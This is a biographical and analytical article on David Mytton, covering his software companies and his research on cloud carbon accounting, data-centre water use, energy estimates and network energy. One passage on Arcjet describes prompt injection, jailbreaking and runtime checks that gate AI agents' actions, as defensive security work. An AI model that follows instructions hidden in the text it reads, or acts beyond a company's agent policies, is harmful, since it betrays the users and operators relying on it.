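# David Mytton: from server-monitoring founder to researcher on the energy and water use of computing

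## Who is David Mytton, and which companies has he built?

David Mytton is a British software entrepreneur and a researcher on the environmental footprint of computing. He runs Arcjet, which sells security software to programmers, and he earlier co-founded Server Density, a server-monitoring company that he sold to the American firm StackPath in 2018. After StackPath, he studied environmental technology at Imperial College London, went on to doctoral research at Oxford, and published papers on cloud emissions, data-centre water and the reliability of energy estimates. Because of this research, journalists quote him on how much electricity and water artificial intelligence uses, and his website lists The Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and Sky News among the outlets that have featured the research. He had spent about fifteen years building and running software on servers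 before he took up the subject, which explains his familiarity with the machines, but his claims about their energy use depend on the evidence in his papers.

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers, for example by sending a web page or looking up an account balance. It usually runs day and night. A data centre is a building or room that supplies servers with power, cooling and network connections. A business can buy its own servers and house them in a data centre, or it can use the public cloud, which means renting computing on demand from a company that owns the machines, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Either way, somebody needs to know when a server runs short of memory or stops responding, preferably before customers notice. Server monitoring software takes regular readings from each machine, stores them, and sends a warning when a reading crosses a set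 limit.

### Olate and Server Density

Mytton's first company, Olate, grew out of a website that he started in 2003 to teach himself PHP, a programming language for websites. He wrote a free download manager, then a paid product that let other developers sell and license their own software. *Boxed Ice's application to Mini Seedcamp London 2009* dates the company to 2005, when Mytton was at sixth-form college, while his CV has it running from April 2004. Olate employed three people and sold two software packages. It was sold at the end of 2007, and one of the buyers was eConversions, a London internet company where Mytton already worked part-time. There he led development of welovelocal.com, a review site for local businesses, and set up its servers himself.

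He started writing Server Density in February 2009, during the second year of a law degree at the University of Birmingham. A test version was ready on 9 March, and on 6 April he formed a company, Boxed Ice Ltd, to sell it. His pitch was that existing monitoring tools were badly designed, fiddly to set up and priced for large enterprises. He had less competition than he would have soon afterwards. Datadog, now a major monitoring company, did not yet exist, as he recalled on the podcast Tech on the Rocks. He told prospective investors that if he had to choose between university and a successful company, he would choose the company. His CV lists the law degree as running for its normal length, to 2010.

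The product consisted of an agent and a web application. The agent was a small Python program that customers installed on each server. It collected figures such as memory use and load average, a measure of how many tasks are running or waiting for the processor, and sent them to Server Density. The web application graphed these figures and sent an email or text message when something went wrong. The graphs also helped administrators plan, because if memory use had been rising for several months, they could estimate when to buy more.

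Mytton made the agent open source, so anyone could read and reuse its code. That presumably helped with administrators who were wary of putting a stranger's program on their most important machines. He also built the database behind the graphs. Each monitoring reading is a value with a time attached. New readings arrive constantly, old ones hardly ever change, and people nearly always request them by period, such as the last hour or month. A time-series database, unlike a general-purpose one, organises its storage around that pattern. By 2018 the company said it was receiving more than 12 billion readings a day, or about 140,000 a second.

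The early money came from Seedcamp, a London fund that backs very young companies. Mytton went to one of its one-day events in April 2009 and to its main competition that September, where Seedcamp (2009) hosted 22 teams and named Boxed Ice among the winners. According to Mytton's *Seedcamp 2009 Winner*, there were six winners, and the prize was an investment of up to €50,000 for 5 to 10 per cent of the company. Server Density also took money from individual investors, but it relied largely on customer revenue until its $1.5 million seed round in December 2015, more than six years in. In 2016 the company also started HumanOps, a series of events about the people who keep servers running and how interrupted sleep and constant alerts affect them. Engineers from Facebook, Spotify and Yelp took part.

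### The sale to StackPath

On 14 May 2018 StackPath (2018) announced that Server Density was "merging" with it. StackPath, based in Dallas, ran a content delivery network, a set of servers in many cities that hold copies of a website's files so that visitors can download them from nearby. It also sold security filtering that ran on the same servers. It was not a merger of equals, since D Magazine reported that Server Density had 20 employees and was the sixth company StackPath had acquired in about two years.

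StackPath's deal with Server Density is better described as an acquisition than a merger, though StackPath's chief executive, Lance Crosby, called it a merger. In TechRadar's *Meet the company that wants to be the "Amazon of the edge"*, the interviewer asked him why he used that word for such a lopsided deal. Crosby answered that in a typical acquisition the buyer takes the assets and the executives leave, whereas here the entire team was coming across. Keeping the staff doesn't change who owned the company afterwards. Mytton's own page calls the deal an acquisition, as does Jameson Legal's *DLA Piper advises StackPath on its acquisition of Server Density* (2018), a notice about the work of StackPath's own lawyers. A court filing from 2024 also says that StackPath "acquired" Server Density Limited. The parties did not disclose the terms, so the public record doesn't show how well Mytton or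 his investors did out of it.

The size of the business is also not quite clear. The press release said it had more than 1,000 customers in 75 countries, while Mytton's page and a biography of him at The Conversation say more than 700. None of these sources defines a customer, and the lower figure may simply be older. The release also said the agent ran on "millions of servers". That would average at least a couple of thousand servers per customer, which seems a lot for a service meant to be cheap and simple. Perhaps the count included people who used the open-source agent without paying.

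Mytton became StackPath's vice-president of product engineering and stayed until December 2019. According to DatacenterDynamics' *David Mytton*, he ran product engineering "for a team of 300+" with $200 million in annual revenue. On his own page, he writes that he joined an organisation of more than 300 people to lead product engineering across a suite of security products. His account is probably right. ChannelE2E reported that StackPath's revenue was running at almost $200 million a year in January 2018, so the $200 million was for the whole company, and the 300 people were most likely the whole company too. He also says he was responsible for launching StackPath's edge computing platform, which let customers run their own programs in the company's scattered sites instead of in a few large, distant data centres.

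StackPath raised $216 million in 2020 to pursue edge computing, bringing its total to $396 million. In August 2023 it sold its content-delivery customers to its larger rival Akamai for about $45 million, and it shut that service down in November. The remaining business could not cover its costs. StackPath ABC's *Notice for the Commencement of Assignment for the Benefit of Creditors* (2024), filed in a Delaware court, records 2023 revenue of $77.3 million and an operating loss of $93.5 million. On 13 June 2024 StackPath handed its assets to a trustee for its creditors, a cheaper and quicker alternative to bankruptcy.

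The filing attributes the failure to price competition in content delivery and weak demand for the edge platform. An industry analyst was much harsher in Streaming Media Blog's *StackPath Closing Down Company, Will Liquidate Assets* (2024). He described constant management changes and no clear product focus, and said the company had overinflated its revenue and customer deployments. He had met StackPath's managers between 2017 and 2019, which overlaps with Mytton's time there, and thought the company was beyond saving by 2020. He does not mention Mytton, and nothing in the filing connects Mytton with the failure, which came four and a half years after Mytton left. But the $200 million figure in Mytton's biographies originally came from StackPath, so it deserves some caution given the analyst's account.

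### Console and Arcjet

Mytton next co-founded Console, a weekly newsletter of short reviews of software tools for experienced programmers, in November 2020, while he was also working on sustainable computing. He thought these programmers had no good place to find such tools. The newsletter launched in early 2021, and he says it now has more than 30,000 subscribers and its podcast more than 13,000 listeners.

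Console led fairly directly to Arcjet, where Mytton has been chief executive since June 2023. While reviewing tools each week for Console, he was also teaching himself security through hacking exercises. In *Building the future of developer security at Arcjet*, he describes noticing that programmers had plenty of tools for finding flaws in code before release, but relied on network filters, such as Cloudflare's, once an application was live. These filters check requests before they reach the application. They generally have no information about who is logged in, which plan that person pays for or what they did a minute ago, and programmers cannot test them on their own machines. StackPath had also sold network filtering, so he was criticising a type of product he had inside knowledge of.

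Arcjet puts the check inside the application, as its *Architecture* describes. A programmer adds Arcjet's software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code, to the application and writes rules next to the features that need protecting. When a request comes in, the SDK intercepts it before the application's own code runs and, where it can, decides immediately how to handle it. Arcjet says this adds less than a thousandth of a second.

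Some rules need information that a single server does not have. If a site limits each visitor to 100 requests a minute, for example, the count has to cover all the site's servers. Arcjet's cloud service keeps that count, and the SDK calls the service, which returns "allow" or "deny". Arcjet says this typically adds no more than 20 to 30 milliseconds. The SDK then passes the decision to the application, and the programmer chooses whether to refuse the request, ask the visitor to log in again, or allow the request and flag the account for review. The SDK can also cache a refusal, so that it does not have to call the service each time the same visitor tries again.

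This design has drawbacks. If the cloud service is unreachable and the SDK has no stored answer, Arcjet lets requests through by default, on the reasoning that a security product should not take down its customer's site. That makes more sense for a shop than for a bank, and customers can reverse the setting. Arcjet also runs behind the network filters rather than replacing them, and it leaves the crudest attacks, which flood a site with traffic, to the hosting company.

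Investors have put about $12 million into Arcjet. Seedcamp's *Arcjet raises $3.6M seed funding to help developers protect their apps* (2024) announced in September 2024 that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had led a $3.6 million seed round. Seedcamp also invested, fifteen years after backing Boxed Ice. Arcjet (2025) reported that the investment firm Plural and Ott Kaukver, a former chief technology officer of Twilio, led a further investment of $8.3 million in October 2025. In another release the same day, Arcjet (2025) said that more than 500 live applications were using the product.

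Arcjet's description of its product has changed a good deal in that time. In May 2024 the company listed rate limiting, bot protection, email verification and defence against common attacks, which address problems that any website has. Its 2025 funding announcement was about "AI-powered" attacks. On 18 March 2026, Arcjet (2026) introduced detection of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read, hoping that the model will follow them. Arcjet checks the text before the application passes it to the model. Unlike many of the company's other checks, this one always runs in Arcjet's cloud, so customers have to send their users' prompts there.

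Mytton did not present such filtering as enough. In an opinion piece from five days before the launch, listed on his SC Media contributor page, *David Mytton*, he argued that companies guard against jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) but forget to limit what the AI can access.

Arcjet's newest product, which addresses that second problem, tracks and controls AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, such as answering support tickets or paying refunds. Riley (2026), in *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production*, reported the launch on 17 September. Arcjet first lists the agents that a company has running, using activity logs that the company already collects. Before an agent acts, the application sends the proposed action to Arcjet, which compares it with the company's policy and returns a decision. The application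 can then stop the action, ask a person to approve it, or tell the agent why it may not go ahead. A second check covers the result before the work continues. A company could, for instance, cap the refund that an agent may issue, and change the cap without releasing a new version of its software.

Arcjet also links the separate steps of a task because, as Mytton told Riley, trouble can build up over "a series of steps that look perfectly reasonable on their own."

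The change of description is partly marketing, but the mechanism has carried over well. A check inside the application can detect an agent's action that never crosses the network as a web request, which a filter at the edge would miss. Arcjet's *Announcing advanced bot signals to detect automation without CAPTCHAs* makes this argument for the company's whole approach. It is harder to say how many attacks or bad refunds the checks stop, because the published figures, which come from Arcjet itself, measure speed and number of users.

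## How did he come to study computing's environmental footprint?

Mytton first wrote about computing's environmental impact as a cloud customer, several years before he studied it. In December 2015, while the Paris climate talks were in the news, he compared the green-energy claims of four cloud companies for InfoWorld, a trade publication. In *How green is your cloud?* (Mytton, 2015), he ranked Microsoft first, with 91 per cent of its power from renewable sources, followed by Google with 37 per cent, Amazon with 25 and IBM with 14. He thought customers should consider this when choosing a provider, but that few did.

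The comparison was rougher than it looked because Amazon's figure covered its cloud business, Microsoft's came from a report on the whole company, and Mytton could not tell whether IBM's included its cloud. He mostly used the percentages as the companies gave them, and told readers that moving to the public cloud would bring environmental improvements "as part of the deal". By 2020 his main complaint was that customers had no way to check this.

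Mytton returned to university in 2019, the year he left StackPath, to begin an MSc in Environmental Technology at Imperial College London. He chose energy policy as his specialist module. In *DPhil in Engineering Science*, he recalls finding that he could link his experience of cloud computing and software to the science of energy systems. The field also had room for newcomers, as he found only a few people in the UK working on it when he later looked for a doctoral supervisor.

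### What happens to emissions when a company moves to the cloud

Mytton published two papers in 2020, both about carbon accounting. Companies commonly report their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of rules that sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, for example from its backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers its other indirect emissions, including those from making the equipment it buys and running the services it pays for.

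Suppose a firm's own servers use a million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, from a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The firm reports 400 tonnes under Scope 2. It then moves everything to a cloud provider, which does the same work with half the electricity from the same grid. Actual emissions fall by 200 tonnes, but the firm's Scope 2 figure falls by 400, because the provider now buys the electricity. The remaining 200 tonnes belong in the firm's Scope 3, which large companies in some places, including the UK, did not have to report.

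Mytton (2020) made this argument in *Hiding greenhouse gas emissions in the cloud*, a short letter to the editor of Nature Climate Change. "Hiding" is a little strong, since the provider still counts the emissions in its own total, but the link to the customer is lost. Amazon, for instance, did not separate its cloud's emissions from those of its enormous delivery operation. Mytton also wrote, incorrectly, that all the computing emissions of a firm with its own equipment fall under Scopes 1 and 2. The manufacture of its servers belongs in Scope 3 wherever they run, as he correctly explained in an interview for Imperial's website, Dunning's *Cloud computing could be producing hidden greenhouse gas emissions*. So when a firm moves to the cloud, mainly its electricity emissions change scope.

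A firm might still want to report its cloud emissions voluntarily. Mytton's second paper is the more useful of the two because he tested whether a firm could do so. In *Assessing the suitability of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol for calculation of emissions*, Mytton (2020) checked whether customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google could obtain each of the eleven kinds of primary data that the Protocol's guidance requires for a data centre.

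Customers had full access to three of the eleven, all of which describe their own application: the number of users, the units of service and the number of transactions. They had no access to four others: the amount of network equipment, how hard the servers were working, how much power the hardware drew, and the emissions from manufacturing it.

The remaining four were available only in part. A customer could choose Amazon's Virginia region, for example, but Amazon had 55 data centres there. Google published its power usage effectiveness (PUE), but not for its London or Tokyo regions. PUE is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Amazon's published figure for the carbon intensity of its electricity dated from June 2015. A more recent figure would still have been little help to customers who did not know how much electricity they were using.

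Mytton doubted that the companies would release data they regarded as competitive secrets, so he proposed that they do the calculation themselves. They could already divide their costs among customers finely enough to bill for seconds of processor time, and he argued that they could divide their emissions the same way.

For a virtual machine, a rented share of a physical server, the provider would record which data centre ran it and for how long. It would work out the electricity used, including a share of the cooling, and multiply that by the local supply's emissions per unit of electricity over the same period. Then it would add a share of the embodied emissions, meaning those from making the equipment. This would give the emissions per second of computing, which the provider could combine with the customer's billing records.

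Microsoft had announced a tool of this kind in January 2020. It was open only to large "Enterprise" customers and ran inside a paid product, so Mytton could test it only with sample data. He wanted every provider to offer such a tool free to every customer.

Mytton complained to Dunning that customers "have to take their word for it" when cloud companies claim to be green. If the companies do the calculation, as he proposed, customers still have to trust them unless an outside auditor checks the method. He accepted this in the letter, where he called the final emissions figure the most important one even if the underlying data stayed private. That seems reasonable for a firm filling in its annual report, but less satisfactory for anyone trying to find out whether the cloud is greener.

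### What cloud companies disclose now

The three big providers have since done much of what Mytton asked. Computer Weekly reported that Microsoft and Google were opening their emissions data to all cloud customers, and Amazon launched its own tool in 2022. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, did not add Scope 3 emissions until October 2025 (*Customer Carbon Footprint Tool Expands*). On 31 March 2026 it introduced a free, separate console, so a company's sustainability staff no longer need access to its bills (AWS, 2026). It is hard to credit Mytton with much of this, since Microsoft's first tool came before either paper.

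All three companies now cover all three scopes, but they count differently. According to Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology*, Google spreads the embodied emissions of its equipment over four years, while Amazon uses six. If making a server emitted 1,200 kilograms, Google's customers would share 300 kilograms a year and Amazon's 200. For buildings, Google uses 20 years and Amazon 50, while Microsoft leaves out the data centre building. In the letter, Mytton had asked for environmental accounts as consistent as financial ones so that people could compare companies, which they still can't really do.

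Customers still cannot repeat the calculation. Google gives them energy figures only in a private preview. In *Calculate your energy usage*, Amazon tells AWS customers to work out their electricity use from their emissions, and warns them not to use the result for optimisation. An outside firm has verified Amazon's method. A third party has reviewed how Google calculates its customer reports, but the reports have had no such verification.

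### Uptime Institute and Cloud Carbon Footprint

From December 2020 to November 2021, Mytton was a research affiliate at Uptime Institute, an advisory organisation for the data-centre industry. He wrote reports and spoke at members' briefings. In his main report there, *Renewable energy for data centers* (Mytton, 2021), he returned to the kind of claim he had compared in 2015, this time looking at what companies were buying.

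A company can call its electricity renewable by buying renewable energy certificates (RECs). Each certificate represents a fixed amount of renewable generation, and its owner can sell it separately from the electricity. A data centre can therefore run on a grid powered mostly by coal and gas, buy certificates from a distant wind farm that would have operated anyway, and claim to be green. Mytton warned that operators who relied mainly on certificates risked accusations of greenwashing, and he titled a blog post *RECs cannot be used to back claims of 100% renewable energy*. Many operators were turning to power purchase agreements, long-term contracts for the output of particular wind or solar farms, which can help developers finance new ones.

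Even these contracts do not supply solar power at night. In *How data center operators can transition to renewable energy* (2021), Mytton set the goal as "100% renewable energy use 100% of the time", which is much stricter than matching annual consumption with annual purchases. Some operators were testing large batteries to cover the gaps. The percentages in his 2015 post are fairly uninformative by this standard, because an annual average can include many hours of coal and gas power.

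The same issue affects the providers' emissions tools. Amazon and Google both give customers a location-based figure, which reflects the local grid, and a market-based figure, which accounts for the provider's clean-electricity purchases. A customer who looks only at the market-based figure may think its computing has almost no footprint.

Mytton also worked on a way to estimate emissions without the providers' help. Cloud Carbon Footprint is an open-source program, led by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, that reads a company's cloud bills and estimates the energy and emissions behind them. As Cloud Carbon Footprint's *Methodology* sets out, it starts from the fact that a server draws power even when it has nothing to do. The estimate adds a share of the difference between the idle draw and the full-load draw:

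average watts = idle watts + utilisation × (full-load watts − idle watts)

If a server draws 50 watts when idle and 200 watts at full load, its estimated draw at half capacity is 50 + 0.5 × (200 − 50), or 125 watts. That comes to 3 kilowatt-hours a day. The program then multiplies this by the provider's PUE, to include cooling and other overheads, and by the local grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour. With a PUE of 1.2 and grid emissions of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the server's electricity accounts for about 1.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day, before embodied emissions are added.

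The inputs are hard to find. By default the program uses billing data, which does not show how hard a machine worked, so it assumes 50 per cent utilisation. That figure was a 2016 projection for the largest cloud companies' servers in 2020. Mytton had noted in his Journal of Cloud Computing paper that their real utilisation was below 50 per cent. If the server in the example ran at 20 per cent, it would draw 80 watts, and the program's estimate would be more than 50 per cent too high.

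Mytton's code dealt with the other inputs. He wrote a separate project that regularly updates the program's coefficients using idle and full-load figures from SPECpower, a public database of server tests. In December 2021 he added a method for the embodied emissions of Amazon's rented machines. SPECpower does not cover the custom processors that Amazon designs for itself, and Mytton recommends an article whose author measured some of Amazon's machines and found problems with relying on the database. The program's developers do not guarantee its accuracy or regard it as a replacement for the providers' own data. It is probably better for finding which parts of a company's cloud use are large than for calculating the exact total.

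### Oxford

Mytton contacted an Oxford research group in early 2020, while still at Imperial, and proposed a joint paper, which became his 2022 review of data-centre energy estimates. He was therefore already working with the group when he applied for a doctorate in September 2021. He began a part-time DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in Engineering Science in October 2022. His area was energy and environmental informatics, roughly the use of computing and data to study energy systems.

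Mytton's papers came out as public interest in the subject was growing, and he appeared on national television and in several newspapers. He found it rewarding to see the research have an effect, and thought a university post would be a good way to continue it. But he did not want to be a full-time academic, because academia "operates very slowly compared to the startup world". His research proposal was out of date by the end of his first term. He expected a part-time doctorate to take six to eight years, so he planned to publish papers as he went and to put more of his later work into open-source software.

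One paper from this period grew out of a freedom of information request that Mytton had sent to the Greater London Authority. West London was short of grid capacity, and the local network company had given housing developers connection dates as late as 2030. In *Stretched grid?*, Mytton, Ashtine and colleagues (2023) traced the problem partly to timing, since a data centre can be built in two years or less, while the network's upgrades would take until 2029. They also criticised how network companies allocate capacity, because data centre operators reserve enough for a full building long before they fill it and have no financial reason to reserve less. In Ireland, the regulator had found three-quarters of the reserved capacity unused. They favoured charges for reserving capacity, with an expiry date, and prices that vary by location. They doubted that data centres would cut their demand at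 busy times, because operators have promised customers a constant service and would generally switch to diesel or gas generators instead. The argument is sensible, but they did not estimate how much capacity the charges would free, and they took both the charging idea and the point about generators from Microsoft, which has an obvious interest in the rules. Hillingdon Council, in one of the affected boroughs, denied that a lack of capacity was holding up housing.

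It is unclear whether Mytton completed his DPhil. On his own page he dates it 2022–2026 and describes his time at Oxford in the past tense. Four years would be quick for a part-time student who started running Arcjet eight months into the course. He may have finished early or left without the degree. No thesis or public statement about the outcome has been found.

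## What did his research find about water, energy and networks?

Mytton's three most substantial papers deal with the water that data centres use, the reliability of estimates of their energy use, and the energy use of networks. For the first two, he used figures that other people had published, and many of his findings concern how poor those figures are.

### Water

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many data centres get rid of it by evaporating water. Chillers cool a loop of water, typically to 7–10°C, and this water carries heat away from the server rooms. In a cooling tower, outside air passes over a wet surface, some of the water evaporates, and fans blow out the hot, damp air. Mytton (2021), in *Data centre water consumption*, argued that a data centre's total should also include water lost at the power station, which doesn't appear on its water bill. Coal, gas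 and nuclear plants boil water to drive turbines and lose some of it to evaporation.

The paper grew out of a blog post, *How much water do data centers use?*, which the editor of the journal npj Clean Water invited him to submit for peer review in October 2020. In it he relied on PUE, the energy ratio from his cloud papers, and on two similar ratios for water that the industry had already defined:

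WUE (water usage effectiveness) = water used on site ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

WUE-source = (water used on site + water used to generate the electricity) ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

Mytton cites 25.5 million litres of water a year for a small, 1-megawatt data centre with traditional evaporative cooling. If its computing equipment draws the full megawatt all year, it uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, so its WUE is about 2.9 litres per kilowatt-hour. Generating a kilowatt-hour in the US took an average of 2.18 litres of water in 2015. With a PUE of 1.2, the site draws 1.2 kilowatt-hours from the grid for each one that reaches the computers, so generation adds 2.6 litres and WUE-source is about 5.5. With a PUE of 1.93, which Mytton reports for traditional data centres in 2020, generation adds 4.2 litres and WUE-source is about 7.1.

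Mytton concluded that electricity generation is the largest part of a data centre's water footprint. By his own figures, that is true of this site only if its PUE is above about 1.33. The big cloud companies reported PUEs of 1.25 or lower, so at an efficient site with evaporative cooling, the cooling could easily use more water than the power station. The water footprint also depends heavily on the source of the electricity. Wind and solar farms need no water to generate electricity, while a thermal power station may consume almost none or as much as 4.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, depending on its fuel and cooling system. Hydropower in the US averages 16.8 litres per kilowatt-hour because water evaporates from reservoirs, so a company that switches from gas to hydropower may cut its carbon emissions but increase its water footprint.

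In November 2021, the journal published *Author Correction*, in which Mytton (2021) reported that reference 17 was wrong and its link led to the wrong publication. He did not change any of the paper's figures. But reference 17 is the source for both the 2.18-litre average and the hydropower figure, so for more than eight months readers could not check those numbers from the citation.

Mytton put US data centres' water use at 1.7 billion litres a day, about 0.14 per cent of the national total of 1,218 billion. The data-centre figure counts water consumed, meaning lost for good, while the national total counts water withdrawn, including 503 billion litres a day for power stations, which return most of it to rivers and lakes. Data centres' share of the water the country consumes must therefore be higher than 0.14 per cent, though still small.

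Mytton recognised that a national percentage is not much use to a town with a dry aquifer. A medium-sized, 15-megawatt data centre uses as much water as three average hospitals. In South Carolina, Google applied to triple the groundwater it could pump each day while the state was asking the local utility to cut its withdrawals by 57 per cent over four years.

Mytton's main complaint was that data centre operators disclosed too little about their water use. Fewer than a third tracked any water metric, according to an Uptime Institute article that was already about five years old. Amazon published no total for its water use, and Google and Microsoft published totals without separating data centres from offices or saying where the water came from. The much-quoted figure that 57 per cent of data centres' water is drinking water comes from one operator, Digital Realty, in 2019. Its share had been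 65 per cent in 2018. Mytton wrote "in some cases 57%" in his abstract, which is accurate but easy to misread as an industry average.

In *The true cost of water-guzzling data centres*, Ashtine and Mytton called on every operator to publish a water efficiency plan supported by regional figures. This has partly happened in Europe, where the law now requires data centres to disclose their annual freshwater consumption, according to the UK government blog post *AI's thirst for water* (2025). The water used by power stations to generate the data centres' electricity still has to be estimated.

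Analysts still make that estimate in much the way Mytton described. *Estimating data center water use* (2026), a guide to best practice, combines the amount of electricity the computers use with WUE, PUE and the water intensity of the electricity supply. The computers' electricity use largely determines the result, and projections of it vary widely. If the energy estimate is three times too high, the water estimate will be about three times too high as well.

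### Energy

While writing his paper on water, Mytton noticed how quickly sources disappear from the web, and he put copies of all the paper's references online. In his next large project, *Sources of data center energy estimates* (2022), he examined the sources behind other people's work. He and Masaō Ashtine, an energy researcher at Oxford, found 46 English-language publications from 2007 to 2021 that made an original calculation of the electricity used by all the data centres in a country, a region or the world. These publications contained 258 estimates. Mytton and Ashtine recorded which sources each publication had used for servers, storage, networks, buildings and market data, which produced 676 links between a publication and a source.

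They sorted the estimates by method. In a bottom-up model, the researcher multiplies the number of servers by the power each one draws. For example, a million servers averaging 200 watts, in data centres with a PUE of 1.5, would use about 2.6 TWh a year. The researcher then adds storage and network equipment. With this method, researchers can see which component caused a change, but they need good data on how many machines are in use and how much power they draw in practice. Laboratory tests may not represent real workloads, and the database that many researchers use for server power is biased towards efficient servers.

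A top-down estimate starts from totals that a company or government has measured. Ireland's statistics office, for example, used meter readings to show that the electricity use of the country's data centres rose from 1.2 TWh in 2015 to 3.0 TWh in 2020. Such figures are accurate but do not explain the growth. Only one of the 46 publications used a top-down estimate, since most governments collected no such data.

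Extrapolation, the third method, is the one Mytton and Ashtine distrusted most. The researcher takes a baseline from one of the other methods, assumes that energy use follows demand, usually measured as data traffic, and applies a growth rate. In his blog post *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, Mytton accepts that this can work where very few variables affect the outcome. It works poorly for computing because the equipment keeps becoming more efficient, at a rate that is hard to predict.

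Small differences in the growth rate also compound. In a 2013 paper, Corcoran and Andrae used rates of 7.5, 14 and 20 per cent a year without showing exactly how they derived them. Consumption that starts at 200 TWh reaches 287 TWh after five years at the lowest rate and 498 TWh at the highest. After twenty years, it reaches about 850 and 7,670 TWh. Corcoran and Andrae projected only five years ahead, but in 2015 Andrae and Edler adapted their scenarios and extended them to 2030, with a highest estimate for data centres of 8,253 TWh. Andrae and Edler also limited efficiency improvements to 5 per cent a year from 2022, citing online magazine articles as support.

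The Shift Project, a French think tank, then used Andrae and Edler's method in a 2019 report that many newspapers cited. By then there was good evidence against the assumption. Data-centre energy use rose only from 193.7 to 205.2 TWh between 2010 and 2018, while network traffic grew about tenfold, according to the bottom-up study by Masanet and colleagues that Mytton and Ashtine cite. Energy use has grown much faster since. The International Energy Agency put it at 415 TWh in 2024 and projected 945 TWh in 2030, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030*. That projection is roughly a ninth of the 8,253 TWh in the 2015 scenario.

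The sourcing was weak across the whole field, including the better studies. Only 31 per cent of the sources were peer-reviewed, 11 per cent had broken links, and another 10 per cent had citations too vague to trace. Twenty of the 46 publications, or 43 per cent, cited IDC, a market research firm that sells data on equipment shipments. Fourteen, or 30 per cent, cited Cisco, which makes network equipment and tended to replace its old traffic reports with new ones at the same web address. The IDC and Cisco figures are shares of publications, although Mytton and Ashtine's summary could suggest that 43 per cent of all sources came from IDC.

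Reliance on IDC can also make estimates look more independent than they are. Malmodin and Lundén's 2018 study cites both IDC and a 2016 study by Shehabi and colleagues, which cites IDC both directly and through an earlier paper. If IDC had miscounted servers, all of these estimates could be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

Mytton and Ashtine did not try to determine which estimates were right. A figure with a missing source can't be checked but may still be right, and a well-documented model can still have bad assumptions. They advised journalists and other readers to ask how old an estimate and its sources are, whether it comes from measurements or extrapolation, and whether the calculations are available. These are sensible questions for readers who can't rebuild the model, but they can only help rule out an estimate, not confirm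 it.

In *Data Centre Energy Use*, a review for a programme under the International Energy Agency, Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) examined more than 100 publications and graded their quality. They largely kept the three methods but renamed two of them. Extrapolation became "temporal proxy extrapolation", to distinguish it from scaling up one country's figure to the world. Top-down became "aggregated totals", because energy modellers already use "top-down" for models that start from things like economic growth.

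The two reviewers graded seven global studies "low". All seven used extrapolation, and their estimates of data-centre energy use in 2023 ranged from 480 to 2,000 TWh. The studies graded "high" ranged from 210 to 440 TWh. This agrees with Mytton and Ashtine, but the grades are not independent evidence against extrapolation, because the reviewers gave them by judgement and the choice of method was one of their criteria. Their other checks are more persuasive. Adding up regional estimates gave 290–470 TWh, and analysing company data from 60 large operators gave 300–380 TWh, the range they settled on.

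That figure also provides a check on the bottom-up studies. Masanet and colleagues had projected 209.6 TWh for 2023 if existing trends continued, which was 30 to 45 per cent too low if Kamiya and Coroamă are right. The "low" studies had an average central estimate of 1,013 TWh, about three times too high, so extrapolation did considerably worse. But the preferred bottom-up method also missed badly within five years, and its error made data centres look less of a problem. Kamiya and Coroamă advise against projecting more than five years ahead with any method. A 2026 study, *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, still gives a range of 1,800 to 5,000 TWh for 2050.

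Mytton has since become harsher about the field than this record justifies. In a 2025 blog post, *Model, estimate or measure?*, he called the literature on data-centre energy "mostly worthless" and named only two credible research groups: the one around Masanet and Shehabi, and Borderstep, a German institute. Kamiya and Coroamă also praised the data behind a study by Malmodin and colleagues, who belong to neither group. In *Paper Notes*, Mytton had described work by Malmodin's team as the most up-to-date analysis of the sector, and he had written his network paper with two members of that team.

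The argument over data traffic has continued without Mytton. The University of Bristol's *Dr Daniel Schien* lists a February 2026 reply, co-written by Schien in the journal Energy Policy, to a 2024 paper by Castro and colleagues. In the reply's title, Schien and his co-authors accuse Castro's group of "implausible assumptions and flawed modelling" and say that data centres' electricity consumption is not correlated with data demand.

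### Networks

The same assumption is common in estimates for networks, the cables, routers and masts that carry data between data centres and users. Malmodin's team estimated that networks used about 272 TWh in 2020, slightly more than data centres. Mytton, Dag Lundén and Jens Malmodin challenged the assumption in *Network energy use not directly proportional to data volume* (2024), a Journal of Industrial Ecology paper they began in early 2022.

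The usual measure is energy per gigabyte, which is total energy divided by total data. If a network used 10 million kilowatt-hours to carry a billion gigabytes last year, the average was 0.01 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte. A company that sent a million of those gigabytes can report 10,000 kilowatt-hours as its share. This is a reasonable way to divide a known total, because the shares add up to it. But the network would not necessarily have used 10,000 kilowatt-hours less if the company had sent nothing.

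It would have saved very little, because operators build networks for the busiest expected moment, add spare equipment in case something fails, and leave it all switched on. Mytton explains in *How much energy do data centers use?* that a network device's power draw depends on the number and speed of its ports, the sockets that connect it to other equipment. A port that is ready to carry data draws power even when it carries none.

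Mytton, Lundén and Malmodin therefore recommend what they call the power model. In the Carbon Trust's version, which Scope3's *Data transfer* quotes, each user receives a share of the constant baseline, plus a small amount that depends on the data used:

energy = (share of baseline power + extra power for the data) × time

Mytton uses the example of an hour of Netflix on a fixed broadband line. In *Approaches to calculating network / website energy and carbon*, he gives a commonly used intensity for 2020 of 0.0065 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte. If the hour of video takes 3 gigabytes, the energy-per-gigabyte method gives 19.5 watt-hours, and twice as much at a picture quality that needs 6 gigabytes. But Malmodin found that a one-hour Netflix session raised the power draw by only 0.2 watts, or 0.2 watt-hours over the hour.

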